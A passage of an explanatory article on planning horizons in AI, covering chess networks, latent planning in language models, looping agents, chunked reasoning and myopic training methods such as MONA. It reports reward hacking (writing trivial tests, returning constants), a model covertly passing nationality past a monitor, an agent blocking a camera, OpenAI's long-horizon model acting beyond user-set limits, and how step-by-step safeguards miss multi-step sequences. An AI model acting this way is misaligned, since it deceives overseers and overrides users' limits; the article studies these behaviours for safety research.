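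Seven moves in this count are only four turns by the player and three by the opponent, and a chess game often lasts 80 such moves or more. Beyond its internal lookahead, the network has to rely on learned judgements of which positions and moves tend to lead to wins.

### When habits override lookahead

A network can have both habits and internal lookahead, and the two can lead to different moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such conflicts in the same Leela network. They applied its output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows the move the network would output if it had no further layers.

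In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

The internal lookahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles. The square of the third move still had an unusually large influence. Probes read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

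Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Its later layers put increasing weight on protecting its king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test this explanation, they altered the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had got wrong but failed 129 that the original had solved.

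With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than remove an override, perhaps because puzzles generally reward aggressive moves. The last layer also improves play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

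The network seems to have learned caution from ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where caution is wrong. The training procedure seems a less likely explanation. It teaches the policy to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution.

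A sacrifice gives up material now for a larger gain later, so in these positions the habit makes the network's play more short-sighted than its lookahead allows. Someone who tested only its moves would underestimate how far ahead it can look. The full engine can also find the forgotten solutions without retraining if it searches for long enough.

### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it outputs probabilities for only the next token, so it has no explicit lookahead. Latent planning would mean that its activations represent a later word and that this representation affects what it writes now.

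The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line of verse about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that the 2025 researchers found an internal representation of the rhyming word before the model wrote it. When they altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

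Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define latent planning more strictly. They require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Predicting later words from the activations is not enough. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many future tokens, but continuing the series takes no planning.

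Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, so the later word determines the earlier one. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

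Hanna and Ameisen found features, or patterns of activation, in the models that represent the coming noun. Switching these off made the models worse at choosing "an". When models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they have an early form of the same mechanism. However, the plan reaches only one word beyond the article.

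Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60 per cent with an exact rhyme. They then weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that clearly set up the new sound. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. The models seem to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line and select a word that fits.

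The models showed some signs of short plans. A few features represented a specific upcoming word and could lead a model to write a whole phrase, such as "in the night". These features were more common in larger models but appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, to find where they store the coming rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next token. But patching the line-break position changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63 per cent of completions switched to the new rhyme. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent.

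| Model | Does changing the activations at the line break change the rhyme? | Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes, up to 63% of the time | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | Almost never | Little sign of it |
| Qwen3-32B | Almost never | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Almost never | Not tested |

The other models kept using the activations at the rhyme word while they wrote the second line. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen-3 models look back for the rhyme sound near the end of the line. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, five attention heads copy the rhyme information to the line break, and the model uses it from there.

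Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Probing can mislead, since the Qwen and Llama models contain rhyme information at the line break but barely use it there.

### How far the foresight reaches

In a couplet, the second line can be expected to rhyme with the first. Later words are harder to predict in ordinary text, and models' activations contain correspondingly less information about them. Ma and Rui found that, on general text, probes trained to predict the eighth token ahead did about as well as guessing from overall token frequencies.

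In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks. At each point in the written reasoning, they used probes to try to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. The 12 tasks ranged from common-sense questions to logic and mathematics.

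The probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. The probes predicted further ahead on a few tasks whose written reasoning follows a regular pattern.

The probe also tended to predict the final answer accurately only late in the reasoning. In one task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and outputs whether the total is odd or even. When the trained model had one digit left to check, the probe's prediction was no better than chance. After the last digit, it was 97 per cent accurate. This task is a hard test of planning, because a model could compute the answer early only by doing all the counting internally, and without written reasoning the models' answers were near random.

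On common-sense and factual questions, the probes could often guess the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But the probes were less accurate than the model's direct answers, so Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression rather than a plan. The early activations also gave little reliable information about how long the reasoning would be, except in tasks where the length of the question indicated it.

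A model's activations contain somewhat more information about the upcoming text at the start of a paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the paragraph break. One method came about as close to the real paragraph as a model that had seen only the paragraph's first five tokens. It identified at least the general subject area in 76 per cent of cases but recovered moderately detailed content in only 3 per cent. Attempts to reconstruct an outline of the whole text recovered little beyond the subject.

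Pochinkov and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-9B to write about two unrelated topics in successive paragraphs. The model's activations contained little about the second topic until the paragraph break, even though the prompt had specified both. The researchers describe the model as "relatively myopic".

An early plan may also change. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, gave 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and asked the models to continue the series. When the distribution's mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. The models' later numbers moved towards the correct mean. When the researchers then gave Llama only its own 64 numbers to continue, its first number averaged 9.4.

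Yan and colleagues suggest that text written by people or drawn from outside sources leaves a model uncertain, so it relies on general expectations at first, and that its plan becomes more stable as its own output accumulates and makes the context more familiar. The size of the effect varied. Qwen's first number in the same condition averaged 8.5. With a true mean of 30, Llama's first number was further off when it continued its own series.

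In another experiment, the same models produced sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. The activations predicted nearby guesses better than distant ones, as the other studies would suggest. But they predicted the guess eight tokens ahead increasingly well as the sequence went on. Yan and colleagues interpret this as stronger planning. However, the models always chose the most likely token, so the sequences may have become repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict without a plan.

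These studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Probes can overstate planning by finding information that the model does not use, and they can miss plans stored in a form that the probe can't decode. Patching avoids the first problem, but researchers have mostly applied it to short, artificial tasks.

### What carries language models further

The chess results show that a network with no explicit search can still have a long behavioural horizon. Language models can also stay on topic for pages and complete long tasks, although in most of these experiments their measured foresight covers a few tokens, or at most a line or paragraph. Their long-range competence must therefore come largely from habits learned in training and from text they have already written and can reread. This is an inference from the short-range measurements, since none of the studies traced the causes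 of a model's behaviour throughout a long task.

A model can learn habits that serve a distant outcome without representing that outcome. For example, it may start a programming project by writing tests because projects in its training data that started this way tended to succeed, even if nothing in its activations represents the finished program. A written plan helps differently because an agent can return to it many steps later, however little the model can hold in its activations.

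The inference is weaker for the largest current models. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and in several of them the larger models planned more. Training methods may also matter. In ordinary pretraining, a model always receives the correct previous words, even when its own choice would have led to a dead end. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan more if they have to continue from their own choices, as they do in some forms of reinforcement learning. The model that Xu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning still had short foresight, but it was a small model.

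Developers can't turn down a network's internal foresight the way they can lower H. It depends on what the network learned, and researchers can only estimate it afterwards. Even if they find that it is short, the model's behaviour may not be short-sighted, because the model can still rely on its learned habits and the text it writes.

### Training lookahead into hidden states

Some developers are trying to lengthen this foresight deliberately. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple called latent lookahead. At selected points, before writing a token, the model feeds its hidden state, the list of numbers from which it normally predicts the next token, back in as input and repeats this for a set number of steps. Training teaches the first hidden state to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. The states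 can influence one another in both directions, so information about later tokens can change the choice of the next one.

Noci and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills the cells in order has to look ahead to the later cell or guess.

They compared the method with ordinary training and with a model that received extra "pause" tokens, which add computation but do not train the model to predict the future. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ProsQA is a set of logic questions.

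| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens made no difference in the full-size Sudoku, so extra computation alone does not explain the large improvement there. The gain in the maze task was small. All four tasks are puzzles in which a later constraint determines an early choice, and the results provide little evidence about ordinary writing.

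In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) add lookahead only during training. Extra modules learn to predict the network's own later hidden states, some one token at a time and others directly several tokens ahead. This pushes the network to include information about the future in its current hidden state. The researchers remove the modules after training, and the model then generates text in the usual way with no extra computation.

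In 1-billion-parameter models, the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt rose from 8.8 per cent with ordinary training to 11.3 per cent. An earlier method that predicts hidden states only one token at a time had already reached 10.6 per cent, so the longer jumps added less than one percentage point. Proving that the network plans further ahead would take patching experiments like those on Leela, not just these scores.

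The two methods would look very different to an auditor. Apple's model performs a set number of hidden steps when it runs, and a developer could report or limit that number. With Shi and colleagues' method, the deployed model is an ordinary next-token predictor, and any foresight it gained is in its weights.

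## Language-model agents that replan in a loop

A language model whose foresight covers only a few words can still work on one task for hours if a program keeps calling it. The program gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs a loop:

1. Assemble the current state as text: the instructions, the latest results and some record of earlier steps.
2. Let the model reason in writing about what to do next.
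3. Carry out the action it chooses, such as a web search or an edit to a file.
4. Add the result to the text and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. ReAct, a 2022 method that many later agents build on, alternates reasoning and action in this way and keeps everything in one growing text.

An MPC controller also acts once and then decides again from the new state, but its loop differs from the language-model agent's in what goes into each decision and what remains afterwards.

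| | MPC controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Measurements | Text in the context window, which is all the model can read at once |
| Prediction | An explicit model, run for H steps | Whatever the model writes down or represents internally |
| Objective | A formula for cost | Instructions in words, plus tendencies learned in training |
| Action | The first step of the plan | One tool call |
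| Rest of the plan | Discarded | Usually still in the text at the next step |

A controller's code specifies H and the cost formula, but a typical language-model agent has no number like H. It may write out ten future actions at one step and act without any stated plan at the next, so a developer can't cap its lookahead depth by changing a setting.

The surviving plan matters even more. With H = 23, the robot behind the U-shaped wall kept computing the same plan and never moved. If it had a note listing the 27 moves home, produced by a person or a single longer search, it could get home without lookahead by reading off one move per step. Even a note with only a count of how often it had stood still would change the state it plans from, and might lead it to try something else.

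### What carries over between calls

An agent that has to convert 400 documents to a new format might start by writing a task list, then at each step convert the next document and tick it off. No single model call has to represent the whole job. The converted files also store progress, much as the workshop's construction stages did, and the agent can keep notes on problems it has met. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the program can have the model summarize it, then keep only the summary.

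The model's judgement of its own progress also links each call to the next. At each step the model has to decide whether to continue, change its approach or stop, which requires at least a rough estimate of how the work will turn out. That estimate acts as a value function and can be wrong in the same way. If a command fails and the agent records it as a success, later steps build on the mistake.

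An agent can work on a long task with little more than written state. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that searches the web. At the start of each turn, its context contains the question, a report that it rewrites every turn, and its latest action with the result. The program deletes everything else. The context window holds 40,000 tokens, and its contents stay about the same size however long the agent runs.

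The researchers kept the limit on each call fixed and varied the maximum number of turns from 2 to 2,048 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find online. Accuracy rose from 3.5 to 42.5 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or from 5.5 to 50.1 per cent according to its main text. Most of the improvement came between 16 and 128 turns. With 2,048 turns available, the agent used only 80 on average, because it stopped when it judged it had enough information.

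IterResearch, which carries forward a report instead of the full history, averaged 49.1 per cent across six benchmarks. An agent that was trained on the same data but kept its full history in a single 64,000-token window averaged 36.5 per cent. The design also helped models with no special training for it. Compared with ReAct, it raised the BrowseComp score of OpenAI's o3 by 12.7 percentage points and that of DeepSeek-V3.1 by 19.2.

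Training also connects each short call to the end of the run. IterResearch treats every turn as a separate training example but rewards it according to the final answer:

reward for turn t = γ^(T − t) × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

Here T is the last turn. If γ were 0.99, the first turn of a successful 80-turn run would get 0.45 and the last turn 1. The first search therefore gets credit for an answer that arrives 79 turns later, although the model never sees those turns together. The discount favours quicker success, but it shortened the average run only modestly, from 19.1 turns to 18.0.

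### Reasoning in chunks

Long mathematical reasoning provides a more controlled test of whether limiting each call also limits the reasoning as a whole. The model uses no tools and only writes out its thoughts before answering. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) splits this reasoning into chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, a program clears the context and starts a new one with the question and the last 4,000 tokens. It also keeps the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning, because these may contain the plan.

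With chunks of C tokens, a carryover of m tokens and at most I chunks, the total length of the reasoning can reach:

C + (I − 1) × (C − m)

For five chunks this gives 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. For 23 chunks it gives 96,000, although the model never reads more than about 8,000 tokens at a time. Only the limit on the number of chunks bounds the total.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way. On competition mathematics it matched or beat the same model trained to reason in one unbroken text of 24,000 tokens. A version that had to finish all its reasoning within 8,000 tokens did 5.5 per cent worse than the chunked model, which also had an 8,000-token window but could continue reasoning beyond it.

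The chunked model also kept improving when it ran past its training length, while models trained on unbroken text levelled off. Some problems took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve. Shrinking the chunks to 4,000 tokens made little difference. At 2,000 tokens, with about 1,000 carried over, the model did clearly worse but still improved with training.

In one case, shorter chunks seem to have led to longer reasoning. Before any training in the method, the model gained more from extra thinking time with 4,000-token chunks than with 8,000-token ones. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that it is less likely to stop because its context doesn't show how much it has already written. Cutting an agent's context window to keep it brief could therefore make it reason for longer.

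The method works less well when a task needs more memory than the carryover holds. A crossword solver, for example, has to keep every word found so far, and deleting old text can delete answers. Large models not trained in the method were still competitive on crosswords, though this weakness was noticeable. On the mathematics and science tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B recovered nearly all of its usual performance with chunks of 16,000 tokens.

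*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to end a round of reasoning and what to carry into the next. In each round, the model reads only the question and its own latest summary, reasons further, and then writes either a new summary or the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence of rounds when the final answer is correct.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so everything in the two successful attempts gets a credit of +1.73 and everything in the others gets −0.58. A first summary that made the later rounds succeed gets the same credit as the answer, so the model learns to write summaries that are useful in later rounds.

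On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, this method scored 50.9 per cent, compared with 38.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning on unbroken reasoning. For a larger model with 4 billion parameters, the advantage was only two points. Replacing the summaries with ones written by another language model raised the score from 29.5 to 32.4 per cent before reinforcement learning but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.4 afterwards. Training seems to have fitted the summaries to the model's own later reasoning. The loss was small, though, so another reader could probably follow most of their content.

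Chunked reasoning also takes less computing to train. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to think for an average of about 95,000 tokens takes 7 months on one H100 chip with chunked reasoning, compared with 27 months with unbroken text. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build agents with short calls and long runs, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a small context window is a safety measure.

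### Scoring unfinished work

A written plan can guide an agent towards a distant goal, but writing a plan down doesn't show whether it is good. To judge this, developers can add a critic, a model that scores a partial trajectory (the actions and results so far). The critic's score serves the same purpose for a language-model agent as a terminal value in a game-playing program.

A common type is the process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution instead of only the result. To produce its training data, people or a stronger model can mark each step as right or wrong. Developers can also generate this data automatically by running an agent several times from the same intermediate point and recording how often it succeeds.

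Suppose an agent is fixing a program and has two possible edits. From the state after the first edit, six of eight continuations end with a working program, so the training target is 0.75. After the second edit, only two of eight do, so the target is 0.25. The process reward model learns to predict these numbers from the text alone. When the agent faces a new bug, the model can score edits like the first one higher without running any continuations.

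Success rates after a given point are value estimates in the strict sense, because they depend on everything that follows. Correctness marks cover only the step itself, and a correct step may not bring the agent closer to completing its task. A critic trained only on such marks can catch errors, but it extends the behavioural horizon much less than one trained on success rates.

Many agent tasks, like Go, give no reward until the end, so a critic trained on final outcomes can make even a one-step choice far-sighted. But picking the highest-scoring candidate also favours candidates whose values are overestimated, as in Hallak and colleagues' Atari experiments.

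### Traps, beam search and FLARE

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* examines agents that have no such estimate. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, in which the model scores each available action by how plausible it looks now and takes the best one. The main experiments use knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which an agent answers a question by moving from one item to the next. To find out where a film's director was born, for instance, it goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Every graph contained a valid path to the answer, so failures could not be due to missing information.

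The researchers built traps, actions that look best at the first step but lead to a bad part of the graph. When the agent chose one step at a time, it fell into 55.6 per cent of them and rarely recovered from a mistake. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, and all of them failed when they forced the trap.

Beam search keeps the eight best-looking partial paths instead of one, but it still ranks paths by how good their steps look. The paper proves that this remedy can fail at any beam width. If there are more decoys than places in the beam, and each looks better than the right action, the search discards the right action immediately.

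The paper's own method, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), is a tree search with receding-horizon replanning. A language model proposes a few actions, and the search simulates paths up to three steps long. The model compares and scores several complete paths, and the search values each action at the average score of the paths that include it. If paths through action A score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while paths through B score 0.4 and 0.8, the search chooses B because its average is 0.6 and A's is 0.2, even if A looked better at first. The agent carries out only that action, then searches again from the new state.

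| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error | Correct answers on complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The last column averages results for four language models in two agent frameworks. In one framework, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 73.9 per cent of the questions with FLARE, while the much stronger GPT-4o answered 68.6 per cent when choosing one step at a time. In the other framework, both answered about 58 per cent.

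The paper also proves that "one-step lookahead" can succeed where any choice based only on immediate scores fails. Its proof counts the rewards for the current action and the next one, so this is H = 2 in the workshop's terms. The failures it proves depend on scores that ignore the future, not on choosing one action at a time. In the workshop, a one-step planner with exact values built the factory at once.

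Most of the questions need no more than four moves, so a three-step search covers much of each task. The questions are therefore a weak test of long-range planning. FLARE also differs from the two-step lookahead in depth, search method and how it scores paths, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Its scores may already reflect what lies beyond the third step, since a language model can estimate how promising an unfinished path is.

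A test in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home where agents carry out household tasks, involves longer sequences. ReAct completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks. An agent that planned by tree search and followed the plan to the end completed 73.5 per cent, and FLARE, which replans after each action, completed 77.8 per cent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without any tree search. As in MuZero, training had apparently given the network most of what a search would have added.

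### Why long tasks still fail

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* attributes long-range failure to the way agents choose actions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, find a wider range of causes. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in stages, measuring a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it.

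Success held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply at a point that depended on the kind of task. Simulated robots that reliably managed one step could fail when they had to complete three in a row, while agents working with databases lasted longer. Once both had passed the drop, the stronger and weaker models became harder to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. Planning errors were prominent, particularly in the choice of intermediate goals, and they often came early and undermined later steps. Agents also misread instructions, missed changes in the environment, or lost information that no longer fitted in the context. Some ignored a rule that was still in their context. In one example, a user forbids any change to a company's payment tables, and the agent later proposes one during a clean-up step.

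The paper concludes that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Memory has a smaller share in its overall totals, where memory limits, forgotten rules and false assumptions together make up 27.5 per cent. The sorting of failures is also uncertain. The researchers checked the language model against a human on only 40 trajectories. The model and the human agreed closely, but two human annotators agreed with each other less well.

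Lookahead like FLARE's would address only some of these failures. In the knowledge graphs, the state was always explicit and the agent had no rules to remember. If an agent overlooks the ban on changing payment tables, simulating three steps ahead will help it find a better way to make the forbidden change.

An agent that forgets can keep its goal but lose its restrictions. IterResearch and InftyThink+ repeat the original question in every round and carry everything else forward only in a report or summary. If the agent learns of a restriction halfway through a task, the next version of that report or summary can omit it. This makes the agent less reliable over long runs, but not more short-sighted in the sense that Holtman's safety case requires.

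### What a task time horizon measures

The best-known figures for how long agents can work come from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Its 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The true value could be much higher, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

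This time horizon measures competence, not how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent carries out each step of a task correctly with probability 0.99 and can't recover from mistakes. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its reliability rises to 0.999, it has the same chance of completing 693. Its time horizon has grown tenfold, although it plans no further ahead and may simply be working through a list.

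Conversely, a chess program can weigh the outcome of a whole game and still be unable to do a ten-minute office task. METR's figures are still relevant for limiting an agent's run length, because they indicate how much a model could get done before the limit, but they can't be used to tell whether a cap on lookahead is working.

### Checking sequences of actions

Longer runs also make agents harder to supervise. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When it met an obstacle, the model often kept trying, whereas earlier models tended to stop and report back. It sometimes took actions outside the limits its users had set. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

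Many safeguards check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. According to OpenAI, this is no longer enough when a task takes hours or days, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. These checks have a horizon of one step, so an agent with a longer behavioural horizon can get past them.

OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. The company also built new tests from the incidents it observed. It found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, in line with the forgotten rules that Wang and colleagues describe. It trained the new model to retain instructions better.

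Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. These are the company's own assessments of a model that few people could use, and OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

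## Capping the horizon in training rather than in search

IterResearch's training credited the first of 80 turns for an answer that came 79 turns later, and AlphaZero's network was trained to predict the final results of whole games. In both systems, each call or search was short, but training gave the network long-range information. Myopic training, which credits each action only with its immediate or near-term reward, removes this source of long-range information.

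Capping the horizon in training looks like a stronger limit than capping lookahead depth. An agent with a capped search can still use far-sighted values or follow far-sighted habits, whereas myopic training removes the incentive to learn them. If the workshop agent trains with γ = 0, it compares a reward of 1 for selling with 0 for building, so it sells. It also never learns that a half-built factory is worth anything.

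However, such an agent will do poorly at any task whose early steps earn no reward. Developers who want a useful agent have to supply foresight in some other way.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on an overseer for foresight. They designed the method to prevent some forms of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it.

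In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets the high reward only through a combination of two or more actions. For example, it might block a sensor and then do something the sensor would have recorded. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen.

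The table shows what an agent learns to maximise when it takes action a in state s and reaches state s′.

| Training method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) + γV(s′) |
| Fully myopic training | r(s, a) |
| MONA | r(s, a) + A(s, a) |

The approval term A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a formula or another model, and can do lengthy research before making the estimate. But the estimate must not depend on what happened after the action.

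MONA requires few changes to an existing training setup. The developer splits each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval for each step to that step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a complete task.

Suppose the workshop's overseer knows that factories pay well, and gives building an approval of 33 and selling an approval of 29. Building scores 33 and selling scores 30, so the agent builds. If the overseer doesn't know that factories pay well and gives both actions the same approval, the agent sells. It sells even if its own world model predicts the factory's income, because training never rewards it for using that prediction.

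### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues make this argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to something included in its objective.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later one. Every later reward counts towards the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, an action's objective counts only the immediate reward and the approval. The paper proves that the agent then has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action directly produces, but nothing later.

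The agent therefore still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action, but no reason to use that action to set up higher rewards or approval later.

The proof is short because the diagram contains the main assumption, that no arrow leads from later states to the approval. The developer has to make that assumption true in practice. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained network can have tendencies that training did not reward.

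### Three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they designed to make multi-step hacking possible. Both methods received the same rewards, including those for intermediate steps, and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solves programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score is mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for long code.

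After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found a hack. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

Over ten runs of each method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, while agents trained with MONA did better on separate tests that the agents had not written. Agents tried hacking strategies during training under both methods. But under MONA, writing easy tests earned no reward for the program's later success, so training did not reinforce it.

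In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the application using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass on information about nationality in a way the monitor missed. The model scored higher than is possible without that information, and changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its performance. The MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

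The monitor's penalty seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed it, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the hidden signalling still appeared. They suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality openly.

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

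### Lengthening the horizon step by step

Camera Dropbox is small enough for value iteration, so the researchers could set the training horizon exactly. They call the general method M-step myopia. Training maximises:

(discounted sum of the rewards in an M-step window) + (approval at the end of the window)

This has the same form as H-step lookahead with a terminal value, with the overseer's judgement in place of V. MONA is the case M = 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where M covers the whole episode. The method gives no weight to rewards beyond the window, like the fixed-horizon value functions mentioned earlier, whereas a low discount factor only reduces their weight.

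When the approval was accurate, the agent with M = 1 did what the designers intended, and hacking became more common as M increased. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varied the number needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer could use this relationship to choose M, but only if they knew how many steps the shortest hack takes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that developers won't know this and will have to estimate it conservatively.

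Another experiment started from a neural network that always hacked. MONA training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training a new network took. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering a hack, at least in this environment.

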